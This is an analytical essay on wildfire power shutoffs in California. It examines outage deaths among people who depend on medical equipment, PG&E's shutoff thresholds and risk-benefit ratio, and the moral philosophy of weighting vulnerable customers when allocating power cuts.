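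His daughter accepted that he had been likely to die soon but thought "it happened sooner than it was supposed to". The autopsy doesn't necessarily contradict her. An autopsy can show that a man's arteries were badly diseased, but it usually can't show whether waking without his machine and hurrying to find oxygen brought on the collapse. Nor can it show that he would have died that night anyway. The official finding is that the outage did not cause Mardis's death, so he should not be counted as a confirmed shutoff death. But a coroner who looks for one underlying disease will seldom attribute a death to a power cut, so a low official count is weak evidence that shutoffs are safe.

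Texas health officials listed "medical equipment failure" and "lack of home oxygen" among the causes of death in the February 2021 storm, according to the Texas Tribune (2021). The state's final count was 246 deaths (Insurance Journal, 2022). Of these, 161 were from cold and 25 from the worsening of an existing illness, a category that includes disrupted dialysis and oxygen treatment.

It would be wrong to report those 25 as equipment deaths. Some of the patients may have missed dialysis because a clinic had closed or the roads were icy, and others may have had illnesses unrelated to any device. On the other hand, if a wheelchair user froze at home, officials would probably have attributed the death to cold. The overall death toll is also disputed. Svitek (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate that the true toll was four or five times the official count, which was 151 at the time. That would mean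 roughly 600 to 750 deaths, but it wouldn't show how many of those people depended on electricity for treatment.

The official count for the 2025 blackout was seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou report that four of the eight came from carbon monoxide or fire. News reports at the time linked some of the deaths to home breathing equipment, but the researchers don't give causes for the other four, so the number of deaths caused by equipment failure is unconfirmed. A death officially attributed to carbon monoxide can also be connected to medical equipment, for example if a family runs a generator indoors to power a ventilator and the fumes kill them.

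### Why harm rises in steps

A person on a ventilator is in little danger from a power cut until the battery runs out. The relevant quantity is the time with neither grid power nor backup. For a cut of length *L* and a backup that lasts *b*, this is *L* − *b*, or zero if the backup outlasts the cut.

Because of this, two short cuts can be safer than one long one. The table compares two schedules that each leave a home without grid power for 120 minutes in total. It assumes the backup recharges fully between the short cuts.

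| Backup lasts | Unprotected minutes, one two-hour cut | Unprotected minutes, two one-hour cuts |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 120 | 120 |
| 30 minutes | 90 | 60 |
| 90 minutes | 30 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 0 | 0 |

For someone who cannot breathe unaided, the schedule matters most when the backup battery lasts 90 minutes. That person would probably die in the single two-hour cut but survive both shorter ones. With a 30-minute battery, either schedule could be fatal.

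The benefit depends on the gap between cuts. After the first hour-long cut, the 90-minute battery has 30 minutes left and needs at least 30 more minutes' worth of charge to last through the second. If it charges half as fast as it drains, the gap must be at least an hour. Under Austin's planned rotation of 10 minutes off and 15 minutes on, such a battery would lose a little charge in every cycle.

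Splitting a cut also adds a risk, because the moment the power goes off is itself dangerous. Someone on a large oxygen concentrator has to reach a cylinder, perhaps in the dark, and two cuts mean doing it twice. Researchers have little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Bean and colleagues cite a 10% rise in hospital admissions linked to South Africa's planned load shedding. *Power outages and pediatric unintentional injury hospitalizations in New York State* cites a 10% rise in children's admissions at a single centre in Cape Town. The matching figures suggest that both refer to the same research. If so, it provides little evidence about adults with equipment at home.

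These steps are compatible with the straight line in the Medicare study. If one person's battery fails after one hour, another's after two and a third's after three, the total harm in a county rises steadily even though each person's danger jumps suddenly. Steps could also explain why Wilner and colleagues found no link between the length of a shutoff and hospital visits. They put the battery life of oxygen concentrators at three to four hours and that of most other backup at under 12 hours, while half of the shutoffs lasted at least 86 hours. By the third day, few people would have had any battery power left. But the researchers had to assume that every home on a circuit was without power for the whole event, and the resulting error could have hidden a real effect of duration.

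A simpler way to estimate deaths is to multiply the customer minutes interrupted by an average death rate, as PG&E's shutoff tool does. The average does not reflect the jumps in risk that occur as people's backup power runs out. Suppose an area has 10,000 customers, including ten people who need powered equipment to stay alive. Two have backup power for an hour and a half, five for five hours and three for ten hours. An eight-hour outage would exhaust the backup of seven people, which gives an average of seven people per 4.8 million customer minutes. The table applies that rate to outages of other lengths, assuming that nobody leaves home or gets help.

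| Length of outage | People whose backup runs out | Prediction from the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 3.5 |
| 6 hours | 7 | 5.3 |
| 8 hours | 7 | 7 |
| 12 hours | 10 | 10.5 |
| 48 hours | 10 | 42 |

For a one-hour outage, the average rate predicts about one person in danger when nobody is. For a 48-hour outage, it predicts 42, though only ten people in the area use life-sustaining equipment. The most serious error for an operator is around five hours. Restoring power after four and a half hours instead of five and a half would keep five people from running out of backup, but the average rate gives that hour the same weight as any other. It also counts one two-hour cut as equally harmful to two one-hour cuts.

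An average can still give a reasonable total for a whole state over a year, because some of its errors cancel out. But to decide which circuit to restore first, a utility needs to know how many people on each one are about to run out of backup. Even Southern California Edison's critical care list, which has a two-hour limit, groups someone who can manage for 110 minutes with someone who can manage for five.

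## Deciding whether a wildfire shutoff is worth its harm

Before a PSPS, a utility has to compare the harm the outage would cause with the harm of a fire that might not start. In 2021, after investigating the shutoffs of 2019, the CPUC ordered California's large utilities to quantify the risks and benefits of cutting the power and of leaving it on. Each post-event report must show this comparison for every circuit or segment and explain how the utility weighed the harm to customers and the public.

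The CPUC leaves the decision to the utility. It has declined to set a minimum wind speed for shutoffs, reasoning that each utility knows its own equipment best. Utilities often rank fire-prevention work by how much risk it removes per dollar, and shutoffs rank very high because they remove nearly all the fire risk from a line and cost the utility little. But regulators reviewing PG&E's 2020 wildfire plan told utilities not to justify shutoffs this way, because the calculation leaves out the harm to customers.

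PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) describes the company's current method and its use in a shutoff on 17 and 18 May. Weather and fire models first produce a list of lines to shut off. A separate risk-benefit tool then compares the two harms for each circuit on the list.

### How a line gets onto the list

PG&E's weather model divides the territory into squares two kilometres on a side. A place can be considered for a shutoff only if it lies in one of the company's high-fire-risk areas and meets all of these minimum conditions:

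| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% |
| Moisture in dead twigs ("10-hour" fuel) | Below 9% |
| Moisture in thicker dead branches ("100-hour" fuel) | Below 12% |
| Greenness of the vegetation, measured by satellite | Below 0.36 on an index |
| Chance that a fire, once started, becomes catastrophic | Above 0.20 |

The moisture limits are based on past fires. According to PG&E's *2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2025), most fires that spread beyond 1,000 acres did so when dead fuel was about this dry. But the plan applies the 12% limit to logs ("1,000-hour" fuel) and the shutoff report applies it to branches, so one of the documents is probably wrong.

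A place that meets the minimum conditions then needs at least one further reason for a shutoff. The main one is a high "catastrophic fire probability", which PG&E builds up from three estimates. Two machine-learning models give the chance that a line will start a fire:

*chance of ignition = chance of an outage × chance that the outage causes an ignition*

The outage model learned from about 650,000 outages since 2008. It uses wind, the height of nearby trees, the age of the poles, soil moisture and how often equipment in that spot has failed before. The ignition model learned from outages since 2015, and considers how dry the air and vegetation are and whether PG&E has set the line to switch off faster after a fault. A third model, the fire potential index, estimates the chance that a fire would become large or catastrophic, given the weather, terrain and type of vegetation. The score combines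 them:

*score = 1,000 × chance of ignition × chance that the fire becomes catastrophic*

A place qualifies for a shutoff if its score is above 6. If a fire there has a 20% chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance of ignition has to be above 3%. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, the chance of ignition only has to be above 1%. Where inspectors have found a dangerous tree or faulty equipment that nobody has fixed yet, PG&E divides the score by a modifier. This is meant to raise the score, so the modifier must be less than one.

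PG&E may also shut off a line that is unlikely to fail, if a fire there would be especially hard to stop. Technosylva, a fire-modelling company, runs more than 100 million simulated fires a day on PG&E's weather data. The simulations extend eight hours ahead, and a place qualifies if the fire spreads faster than about 0.4 mph with flames over 10 feet high. This criterion is meant for rare causes of fire that the other models can't predict well, such as an animal or a stray balloon touching the wires.

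These thresholds are inexact. PG&E gives the cut-off score as 6 in its diagrams and 7 in its text. Its meteorologists may also include places where the forecast wind is 2 mph below the threshold, because weather models tend to underestimate strong winds. Some circuits therefore lose power without strictly passing any threshold.

### How PG&E chose the cut-off

PG&E set the score by running 68 versions of its rules through several years of hourly weather records, which produced more than 2,500 simulated shutoffs. It looked for a version that would have cut power before the worst fires without cutting it too often. The company says the current rules would have called for shutoffs before the Camp Fire of 2018 and the Nuns, Atlas and Zogg fires, and could have prevented them.

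That is encouraging, but PG&E had those same fires in mind when it chose the cut-off. State guidelines reproduced in PG&E's wildfire plan warn that a model may be less accurate in live forecasts than in tests where its users already know what happened. The replays also used reconstructed weather, while a real shutoff depends on a forecast that may be wrong about both the wind and the location.

Choosing the cut-off means deciding how much outage harm to accept for a given amount of fire prevention. PG&E considered how many customers would lose power, for how long and how often. As the company describes the process, it considers medical need only later, in the risk-benefit tool.

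### Inside the risk-benefit tool

For each circuit, the tool calculates

*ratio = harm of a wildfire ÷ harm of the shutoff*

A ratio above one supports cutting the power. PG&E lists the following terms:

| | Harm of a wildfire | Harm of the shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Largest population affected in the simulations, multiplied by a death rate from fire data | Customer minutes interrupted, multiplied by a flat rate of equivalent fatalities |
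| Reliability | None | Customer minutes interrupted, multiplied by the critical customer adjustment factor |
| Financial | Largest number of buildings affected in the simulations, multiplied by a cost per building | A share of the cost of running the shutoff plus a set cost per customer, multiplied by the critical customer adjustment factor |

Customer minutes interrupted are the number of customers without power multiplied by the minutes each goes without it. Equivalent fatalities combine deaths and serious injuries in a single unit. The critical customer adjustment factor gives more weight to outages that affect customers at greater risk, such as those on medical baseline.

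The tool must convert deaths, lost minutes and burned buildings into a common unit to add them up. PG&E (2024) says in its risk filing that it now expresses risk in dollars, as the CPUC wants, instead of abstract points. The conversion also gives extra weight to rare disasters, so a fire that kills a hundred people can count more than a hundred times as much as a fire that kills one. This tends to raise the ratio, because wildfires have more extreme worst cases than shutoffs.

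The flat death rate comes from PG&E's own shutoffs of 2019 to 2021 and six other large outages, including New York's 2003 blackout, Superstorm Sandy and Hurricane Irma. The outages that involved heat or storm damage could make the rate too high for a shutoff on a cool autumn night with a day's warning, while any uncounted deaths in PG&E's own shutoffs would make it too low. PG&E doesn't give the rate in its description of the tool, so outsiders can't easily judge which error is larger.

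### What the adjustment factor changes

Consider a made-up circuit with 1,500 customers, 75 of them on medical baseline. PG&E expects to cut the power for 30 hours, and the adjustment factor is 5. (The real factor may be higher or lower.)

Without the weighting factor, the outage totals 2.7 million customer minutes, including 135,000 for the 75 medical baseline customers. Counting those 135,000 minutes five times adds 540,000, which raises the total by 20% to 3.24 million. The reliability term therefore rises by 20%, and the financial term does too if PG&E weights its costs in the same way.

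The safety term, as PG&E lists it, doesn't change with customers' medical needs. If the flat rate were 0.01 equivalent fatalities per million customer minutes, the tool would predict 0.027 equivalent fatalities on this circuit. It would predict the same number if none of the 1,500 customers had a medical need, or if all of them used ventilators. So the factor accounts for the greater inconvenience and expense of an outage for people on medical baseline, but not for their greater risk of dying from it.

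PG&E's account is ambiguous about whether the factor affects the death estimate. In its list of the tool's inputs, PG&E says it applies the factor to the "customer outage duration". If the tool did that at the start, the death estimate would also use the weighted minutes and would rise by 20% to 0.0324. But the formulas explicitly apply the factor to the reliability and financial terms and leave it off the safety term. If the minutes were already weighted, applying the factor again in the reliability term would count it twice. The formulas therefore seem the better guide, but only PG&E can confirm this. An older description, PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Annex to the Company Emergency Response Plan* (2024), lists the same three terms without any factor.

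PG&E doesn't give the factor's value in its description of the tool or in the passage on shutoff harm in the appendix to its wildfire plan. In that passage, PG&E repeats a state guideline that the estimate should account for vulnerable residents and whether a community has backup power.

Even a large factor may rarely change the result. If the made-up circuit had a ratio of 10 before weighting, a factor of 5 applied to every term, including deaths, would lower it to about 8.3. It would take a factor of 181 to bring the ratio down to one. If the unweighted ratio were 1.1, a factor of 5 would lower it to about 0.92, reversing the result. How much the factor matters depends on how many circuits have ratios close to one, so PG&E should publish the spread of its ratios alongside the factor.

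### The May 2026 shutoff

PG&E decided to go ahead at 5:40 a.m. on 17 May because of gusty north winds, low humidity, the fire simulations and live reports that several fires had already started. It had never begun a shutoff in May before (PG&E, 2026). The company cut power to 4,583 customers on 31 circuits, and 232 of those customers, about 5%, were on medical baseline. The risk-benefit tool gave a ratio above one for all 31 circuits.

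This was a weak test of the tool. The circuits had already passed the fire criteria, so one would expect high estimates of fire harm. The estimates of outage harm must also have been fairly low, because PG&E switched off only parts of many circuits, cutting off an average of 148 customers per circuit. In Lake County, the part of one circuit that it shut off served a single business. In Napa and Sonoma counties, another shut-off part served nine customers, none of them on medical baseline.

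Earlier shutoffs were much larger. In the one that began on 26 October 2019, a single circuit, Apple Hill 2102, had 454,605 customer-hours without power, according to PG&E's wildfire plan. The whole May 2026 shutoff had very roughly 115,000, assuming a typical customer lost power for about 25 hours. Testing the tool on a shutoff the size of the 2019 one would show much more clearly whether it ever advises against cutting the power.

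After the wind died down, crews found a broken insulator, a broken crossarm, a loose ground wire and a balloon on a line. These findings make it plausible that a live line would have sparked somewhere, but they don't show that the spark would have become a catastrophic fire. PG&E's simulations of what might have burned assume that a fire had started.

### How Edison and San Diego estimate fire harm

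Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric have the same duty to compare risks. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a staff draft from a state panel of wildfire and utility experts, compares how the three companies estimate the harm of a fire. When deciding whether to shut off power, all three weigh fire risk against the effect on customers, and they consult meteorologists and fire agencies as well as their models.

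The draft gives more detail on the models the companies use for long-term planning, such as deciding which lines to rebuild. These simulate fires on dangerous days from the past:

| | PG&E | Edison | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2003–2022 | 1980–2021 | 2013–2021 |
| Days simulated | 571 | 29 to 464, depending on the zone | 125 |
| How the company summarises harm | Expected value | Maximum value | Expected value |

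Whether a shutoff seems worthwhile can depend on whether fire harm is measured by its expected value, which is an average weighted by probability, or by its maximum. For example, a fire from one line might do 1 unit of harm on 99 of 100 dangerous days and 200 units on the remaining day. The expected harm is then about 3 units, and the maximum is 200. If an outage does 10 units of harm, shutting off the line is worthwhile when judged by the maximum but not by the average.

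Edison's approach is more cautious about fire. It reports that using averages lowers its risk estimates, and it is developing a second model to capture rare disasters that its simulations miss. San Diego told the board that adding more extreme scenarios would hardly change its average. That is probably true, but it shows how little an average reflects the worst days. The period San Diego uses also starts too late to include October 2007, when power lines started the Witch Fire in its territory.

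PG&E uses averages for planning and maximums in its shutoff tool. This is partly justified because once a windstorm is forecast, the calm days no longer matter, and the company has to consider what a fire could do in that storm. But the maximum also assumes the worst about where the fire starts and how it spreads, which the forecast doesn't determine.

### Which way the errors push

PG&E doesn't list the chance that a fire starts among the tool's inputs, which include customers, minutes, circuits and simulated fires. As described, then, the ratio compares a fire that has already started with an outage that is certain to happen. This may be the largest source of bias towards shutoffs.

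If that description is complete, a ratio above one isn't enough to justify a shutoff. The shutoff does more good than harm only if the chance that the live circuit would start such a fire is greater than one divided by the ratio. That threshold is 10% for a ratio of 10 and 1% for a ratio of 100.

PG&E could reply that its other models must find a serious danger of ignition before a circuit reaches the tool. That is a fair answer for circuits with a high catastrophic fire probability, but not for those that PG&E lists because a fire would be hard to stop, since that criterion is meant to include lines that are unlikely to fail. MGRA (2021), a residents' alliance from San Diego County, proposed a comparison that does include how many fires to expect in each type of wind event and how many of them power lines would cause. MGRA would reserve shutoffs for the most severe weather and use other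 fire-prevention measures when the danger is moderate.

Using the largest simulated losses also favours shutoffs. PG&E's 2024 annex describes a "worst-case-scenario approach" and says its scores are maximum estimates. The 2026 version still uses maximums for fires, but for outages it uses an average death rate and the forecast duration. A worst-case outage estimate would allow for the wind lasting another day, or for a patient whose backup fails. The case for maximums is that a few fires do most of the damage, so a tool using typical losses would miss the fires that shutoffs are meant to prevent. Even so, a fair comparison would use the worst case for both fires and outages, or for neither.

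The tool also favours leaving the power on because its simulations stop after eight hours, although a large fire can burn for days. PG&E acknowledges that this can "significantly understate the risk", and its lead meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even where the ratio is below one. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the ratio can support a shutoff without being able to prevent one. The tool would do more to limit unnecessary shutoffs if PG&E ran longer simulations and then had to explain any shutoff with a ratio below one.

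The listed terms also leave out smoke, which can harm people far from the flames. Smoke matters particularly for medically dependent customers because many of them have lung disease. The reliability term for wildfire is also zero, although a fire that burns the poles can leave a neighbourhood, including people who use oxygen concentrators, without power for much longer than a shutoff would.

Liability gives the utility a reason to cut the power when in doubt. California courts can make a utility pay for damage from a fire its equipment started even if the company wasn't negligent, while most of the losses from a shutoff fall on customers. This incentive doesn't always lead to shutoffs, since PG&E cut off nobody for fire weather in 2022. The tool partly corrects for the incentive by putting a dollar value on customers' losses. But PG&E also chooses the death rate, the cost per customer and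 the adjustment factor, and each of these could be too low, so someone without a stake in the result should check them.

### What the Los Angeles fires add

The fires of January 2025 show how much harm a utility may be trying to prevent. According to the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board, the Palisades Fire killed 12 people and destroyed 6,837 structures, and the Eaton Fire killed 19 and destroyed 9,414. Gusts reached 70 to 80 mph, and a few came close to 100. At the made-up rate of 0.01 equivalent fatalities per million customer minutes, a shutoff would have to leave about 1.7 million customers without power for 30 hours to cause as many deaths as the two fires did.

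But a shutoff can prevent only the fires that power lines would start. In 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man with setting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire, and the US government sued Edison over the Eaton Fire. It would be wrong to assume that a wider shutoff would have prevented all 31 deaths. The case for cautious shutoffs rests mainly on Eaton and older fires that power lines are known to have started, such as the Camp Fire.

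The January fires also burned in conditions where fire models are least reliable. The utilities' models use equations from laboratory fires in winds below 12 mph, which the board equates to about 30 mph in the field. In stronger winds, the simulated fires can become unrealistically long and thin. The equations also leave out burning embers, which can fly far ahead of a fire and start new ones. Many people blamed embers for the scale of the destruction in Los Angeles.

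Technosylva disputes part of this. It told the board that its models capture wind-driven fires particularly well and that it had evaluated more than 5,000 fires. The board's staff replied that the study Technosylva cited defined high wind as anything above about 19 mph, far below the wind speeds in Los Angeles. That reply is persuasive about extreme wind, but it doesn't show that the models fail in more ordinary shutoff weather. Technosylva also plans to release a model that accounts for embers.

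Errors in a fire's predicted speed grow when a model converts speed into area. The board cites an average error of 37% in the predicted rate of spread, even with updated data on vegetation. If a simulated fire keeps the same shape, its area after eight hours is proportional to the square of its speed. A fire that spreads 37% faster than predicted would therefore cover 88% more ground, and one that spreads 37% slower would cover 60% less. The board also reports that PG&E found a "poor correlation" between fire-spread results and the number of structures that real fires destroyed. PG&E has made its planning model less dependent on those simulations, but its shutoff tool still uses them to estimate how many buildings would burn.

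The board recommended several changes to planning models but none to the models that utilities use during a shutoff, because those models use live data and forecasts, experts can correct them, and the amount by which a result exceeds a threshold may not affect the decision. The last reason is sound for wind speed or flame length. It is less convincing for the risk-benefit tool, because a ratio depends on the size of both numbers. A 60% underestimate could turn a true ratio of 2 into 0.8, but it would leave a ratio of 50 well above one.

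PG&E could make the ratio more informative without better fire models. It already estimates the chance of ignition for each place and hour. It could combine those estimates over each circuit and the length of the storm, multiply the simulated harm by the resulting chance of ignition, and publish the ratio with and without that adjustment.

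## Setting how much a medically dependent customer should count

Even with a better ratio, someone would still have to decide how much more an outage should count in a home with a ventilator than in a home without one. PG&E's answer is its adjustment factor, an example of a vulnerability weight, which is a number by which a model multiplies the loss of a customer at greater risk. Choosing that number is a moral decision, even if an engineer makes it while setting up the software.

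Suppose electricity is short and a utility has to keep one of two circuits off for two hours. Circuit A has 2,000 customers, 40 of them medically dependent. Circuit B has 3,000 customers, 10 of them medically dependent. Cutting either would save enough power. Five rules that the utility might follow give different answers:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count every customer minute equally | Cut A |
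| Give dependent customers a larger weight | Cut A if the weight is below about 34, and B if it is above |
| Never cut off a dependent customer | Neither circuit may be cut |
| Protect whoever would be worst off | Cut B if everyone has the same backup, but possibly A if not |
| Share the cut | One hour each, or toss a coin |

### Counting every minute equally

A two-hour shutoff would total 240,000 customer minutes on A and 360,000 on B, so counting every customer equally means cutting power to A. This rule needs no medical records, and nobody can gain by exaggerating an illness. It also seems fair that an hour without power should count the same for every customer.

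In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He thinks the owner may give it to the one, because none of the six stands to lose more than their own life. Taurek is better known for denying that numbers matter, but he also provides an argument for favouring the larger group.

But *Do Numbers Count?* (2019), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, explains that Taurek treats shared property differently. Suppose the inhabitants of a volcanic island buy a rescue boat together. They could sensibly agree that the captain should always go to the larger group. If the volcano erupts when 80 people are at one end of the island and 20 are at the other, and nobody could have predicted who would be where, this policy gives everyone an 80% chance of rescue.

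Customers pay for the grid together, so a utility is more like the captain than the owner of the drug. However, the islanders all face the same loss, and none of them knows in advance which group they will be in. A ventilator user knows that an outage would be worse for her than for her neighbours. Someone who did not know which of the 5,000 customers she would be would have a 1% chance of being medically dependent, and would want the utility to consider how bad an outage would be for her if she were. The boat argument therefore supports counting the harm an outage causes rather than the minutes it lasts. Counting everyone's minutes equally treats two hours without television as the same loss as two hours without a breathing machine, which is hard to defend.

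### What a weight of 34 means

If a dependent customer counts *w* times as much as anyone else, the totals are

*A = 1,960 + 40w*

*B = 2,990 + 10w*

B has 1,000 more customers and A has 30 more dependent ones, so the totals are equal when *w* is 1,000 divided by 30, plus 1, or about 34.3. With a weight of 10, A still has the lower total, 2,360 against 3,090, and loses power. With a weight of 50, B has the lower total, 3,490 against 3,960, so the utility cuts power to B instead.

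A weight of 34 can represent a very small chance of death. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a two-hour cut costs an ordinary household $10 and society would spend $10 million to prevent one death. A weight of 34 then corresponds to an extra chance of death of about 1 in 30,000. Someone who cannot breathe unaided and has no battery is in far more danger than that, while someone with a charged eight-hour battery is probably in less. Any single weight for a whole registry will therefore be much too low for some people on it and too high for others.

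So far, the dependent customers count for more only because they stand to lose more. Many people would also give extra priority to those who are already badly off. In *Equality or Priority?* (1991), the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with two children, one of whom is worse off. Nagel thinks helping that child is more urgent, even if the other would benefit more, though other considerations can outweigh this urgency.

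In the same lecture, Parfit sets out the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. This differs from valuing equality for its own sake. If equality were good in itself, cutting power to the homes that share a hospital's circuit would be an improvement in one respect, because their residents would then be as badly off as everyone else. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection, and the Priority View avoids it.

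Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) describe a Norwegian proposal that quantifies this kind of priority by counting a year of healthy life three times as much for a patient with a large health burden as for one with a small burden. Suppose a two-hour cut does 20 times as much expected harm to a dependent customer as to an ordinary one. A weight of 20 would mean cutting A, but multiplying it by three for priority gives 60, which would mean cutting B.

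A utility should therefore keep the two numbers separate. Doctors and statisticians can test the 20 against evidence, but no study can show whether the 3 is right. If a company publishes only the product, or nothing at all, outsiders can't tell whether it thinks ventilator users are in little danger or gives them little priority.

Uncertainty makes priority harder to apply. An oxygen user with a charged battery may be no worse off than a neighbour unless the battery fails. It is unclear whether the extra weight she gets should depend on how she is likely to fare or on how badly she would fare if the battery failed. Parfit takes up this problem in *Another defence of the priority view* (2012), replying to critics including the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve.

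### Whether small losses can outweigh a life

If a medically dependent customer is given any finite weight, enough ordinary customers can outweigh them. For example, if a ventilator user counts 1,000 times as much as any other customer, 1,001 households missing an evening's television together count for more. Taurek rejects this kind of addition. He writes that many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine".

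T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a case similar to the utility's. A man is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to go off the air for 15 minutes during a World Cup match. Scanlon argues that it must, however many people are watching. He considers the objection each person could make as an individual, and no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as the trapped man's.

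Refusing to add anything up has its own cost, because some losses short of death are very serious. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tries to explain both judgements with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It works in three steps:

1. Measure each person's claim by how much help would benefit them and how badly off they would be without it.
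2. Ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. Add up the remaining claims, giving stronger ones more weight, and satisfy the largest total.

Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, decides which claims are too weak to count by asking whether one could sympathise with a person who put their own claim first. Most of us could sympathise with someone who chose to keep the use of their legs over saving a stranger's life, but would find it much harder to sympathise with someone who let a stranger suffocate to avoid an evening without power.

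On a mild night, when every dependent customer is at risk of suffocating, the inconvenience to everyone else doesn't count under this principle. The comparison is between 40 people and 10, so B loses power. On a very hot afternoon, some of B's other 2,990 customers may be old people who could die without air conditioning, so their claims count too. A fixed weight can't change with the circumstances.

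The principle has a weakness at the boundary, where thousands of claims that are just strong enough can decide the matter, but no number of slightly weaker ones counts. Luptakova and Voorhoeve acknowledge that supporters have to explain where the line falls. For power cuts, it seems reasonable to ignore lost entertainment when someone's life is in serious danger, but not lost heating in a freezing house.

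### Never cutting off a dependent customer

A guarantee of power, like the one hospitals often have in rolling blackouts, would let medically dependent customers plan their lives around it. But both circuits in the example have dependent customers, so the guarantee forbids cutting either one. A utility could interpret it as "cut off as few dependent customers as possible" and choose B, but that would only give those customers a very large weight, and would still break the guarantee. To cut B and keep the guarantee, the utility would have to bring batteries to the ten dependent customers there, move them somewhere with power, or leave their individual meters on.

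Exempting whole circuits also lengthens the cuts for everyone else. Suppose a shortage requires a tenth of demand to be off at any moment. If all circuits take equal turns, each is off for 2.4 hours a day. If half of them are exempt, the others are off for 4.8 hours. Some people on those circuits use medical equipment but never registered, and the longer cuts may outlast their batteries.

Exemption also gives people a reason to enrol without a medical need, because one registered patient protects every household on the circuit. Large weights create the same incentive. With a weight of 50, the utility cuts B. But if ten more households on B enrol without a medical need, B's total rises from 3,490 to 3,980, just above A's 3,960. The utility then cuts A instead, even though A has four times as many people who really depend on power.

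It is hard to know how many people would do this. The registries in California and Texas don't guarantee power, so their enrolment figures are weak evidence of how people would respond to a guarantee. Requiring a doctor's signature would deter some false claims, but a home visit to check the equipment would be fairer to patients without a regular doctor. The visitor could also test the backup battery.

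### Protecting whoever would be worst off

Philosophers call the strict version of this rule leximin. It makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst off, and so on. *Fairly Wired* (2025) works towards a mathematical version for dividing electricity among households. Leximin is attractive because a utility that follows it could tell the person who suffers most that every alternative would have left somebody at least as badly off.

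If all 50 dependent customers have identical needs and 90-minute batteries, the worst-off person is in the same position whichever circuit loses power. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next worst-off person under each option, and so on up the list. Cutting A leaves 40 people without power for their equipment for half an hour, while cutting B leaves only ten, so under leximin the utility cuts B.

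Now suppose one oxygen user on B has a battery that lasts 80 minutes instead of 90. Cutting B would leave that person without oxygen for 40 minutes, while nobody on A would go without for more than 30. Under leximin, the utility now cuts A, leaving 40 people without oxygen for half an hour each so that one person doesn't go without it for ten minutes longer than that. Results like this help explain why Luptakova and Voorhoeve say they know of no policymakers who use leximin to set health priorities. A utility would also need to know the state of the weakest battery on each circuit, which no registry records.

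### Taking turns or tossing a coin

The utility may be able to split the two hours between circuits. The table shows what happens if it does, assuming that all the dependent customers have the same battery life.

| Schedule | Customer-hours lost | Dependent customers whose batteries run out, if they last 90 minutes | If they last 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off for two hours | 4,000 | 40 | 40 |
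| B off for two hours | 6,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5,000 on average | 25 on average | 25 on average |
| One hour each | 5,000 | 0 | 50 |

Taking turns spreads the burden fairly, but whether it protects anyone depends on the equipment's battery life. With 90-minute batteries, it is clearly the best schedule because no battery runs out, although it causes a quarter more customer-hours of outage than cutting A. With 30-minute batteries, all 50 batteries run out, more than under any other schedule, though each person is without backup for a shorter time.

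A lottery is another way to share a power cut that can't be divided. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that utilitarianism alone doesn't adequately explain when fairness calls for a random choice. He holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, a lottery at least gives them equal chances.

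An outcome can be fair in this sense and still be terrible. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if they all get nothing. On this view, a utility could be perfectly fair to customers with equal claims by blacking out both circuits for no reason. Broome thinks fairness can be overridden. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good matters more.

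Taurek would toss the coin. The philosopher John T. Sanders points out that this would mean giving one person the same chance as ten billion. Few people could accept that, which is a good reason to let numbers count when the losses are similar. In the two-circuit example, a coin toss would exhaust 25 batteries on average, while cutting B would exhaust only ten. The toss would also be unfair by Broome's standard, because a ventilator user has a stronger claim to power than someone who wants to watch television. Tossing a coin makes more sense when the two circuits have similar numbers of people with similar needs.

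Repeated cuts raise the further question of whether A, having lost the first toss, should face the same odds the next day. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses Gerard Vong's criticism that Broome's account is unfair when a distribution extends over time. Taking turns avoids this unfairness in a supply shortage, but in fire weather the same line may be the most dangerous every time. *Sharing the Load* (2022) models fairer schedules for fire shutoffs and warns that these schedules may increase the risk of ignition. *Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (2023) rejects equal sharing as the goal and gives more vulnerable communities priority for power.

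### Whether it matters that the person has an address

A utility may have the name and street address of an oxygen user whom a shutoff would endanger, but nobody knows before a fire who would die in it. The fire's possible victims are "statistical" lives. *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, is about whether this difference should matter.

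Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave about twice as much to a named child in a photograph as to a cause described with statistics. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found no such effect. Even if people do feel more for those they can picture, that wouldn't show that those people's lives deserve more weight.

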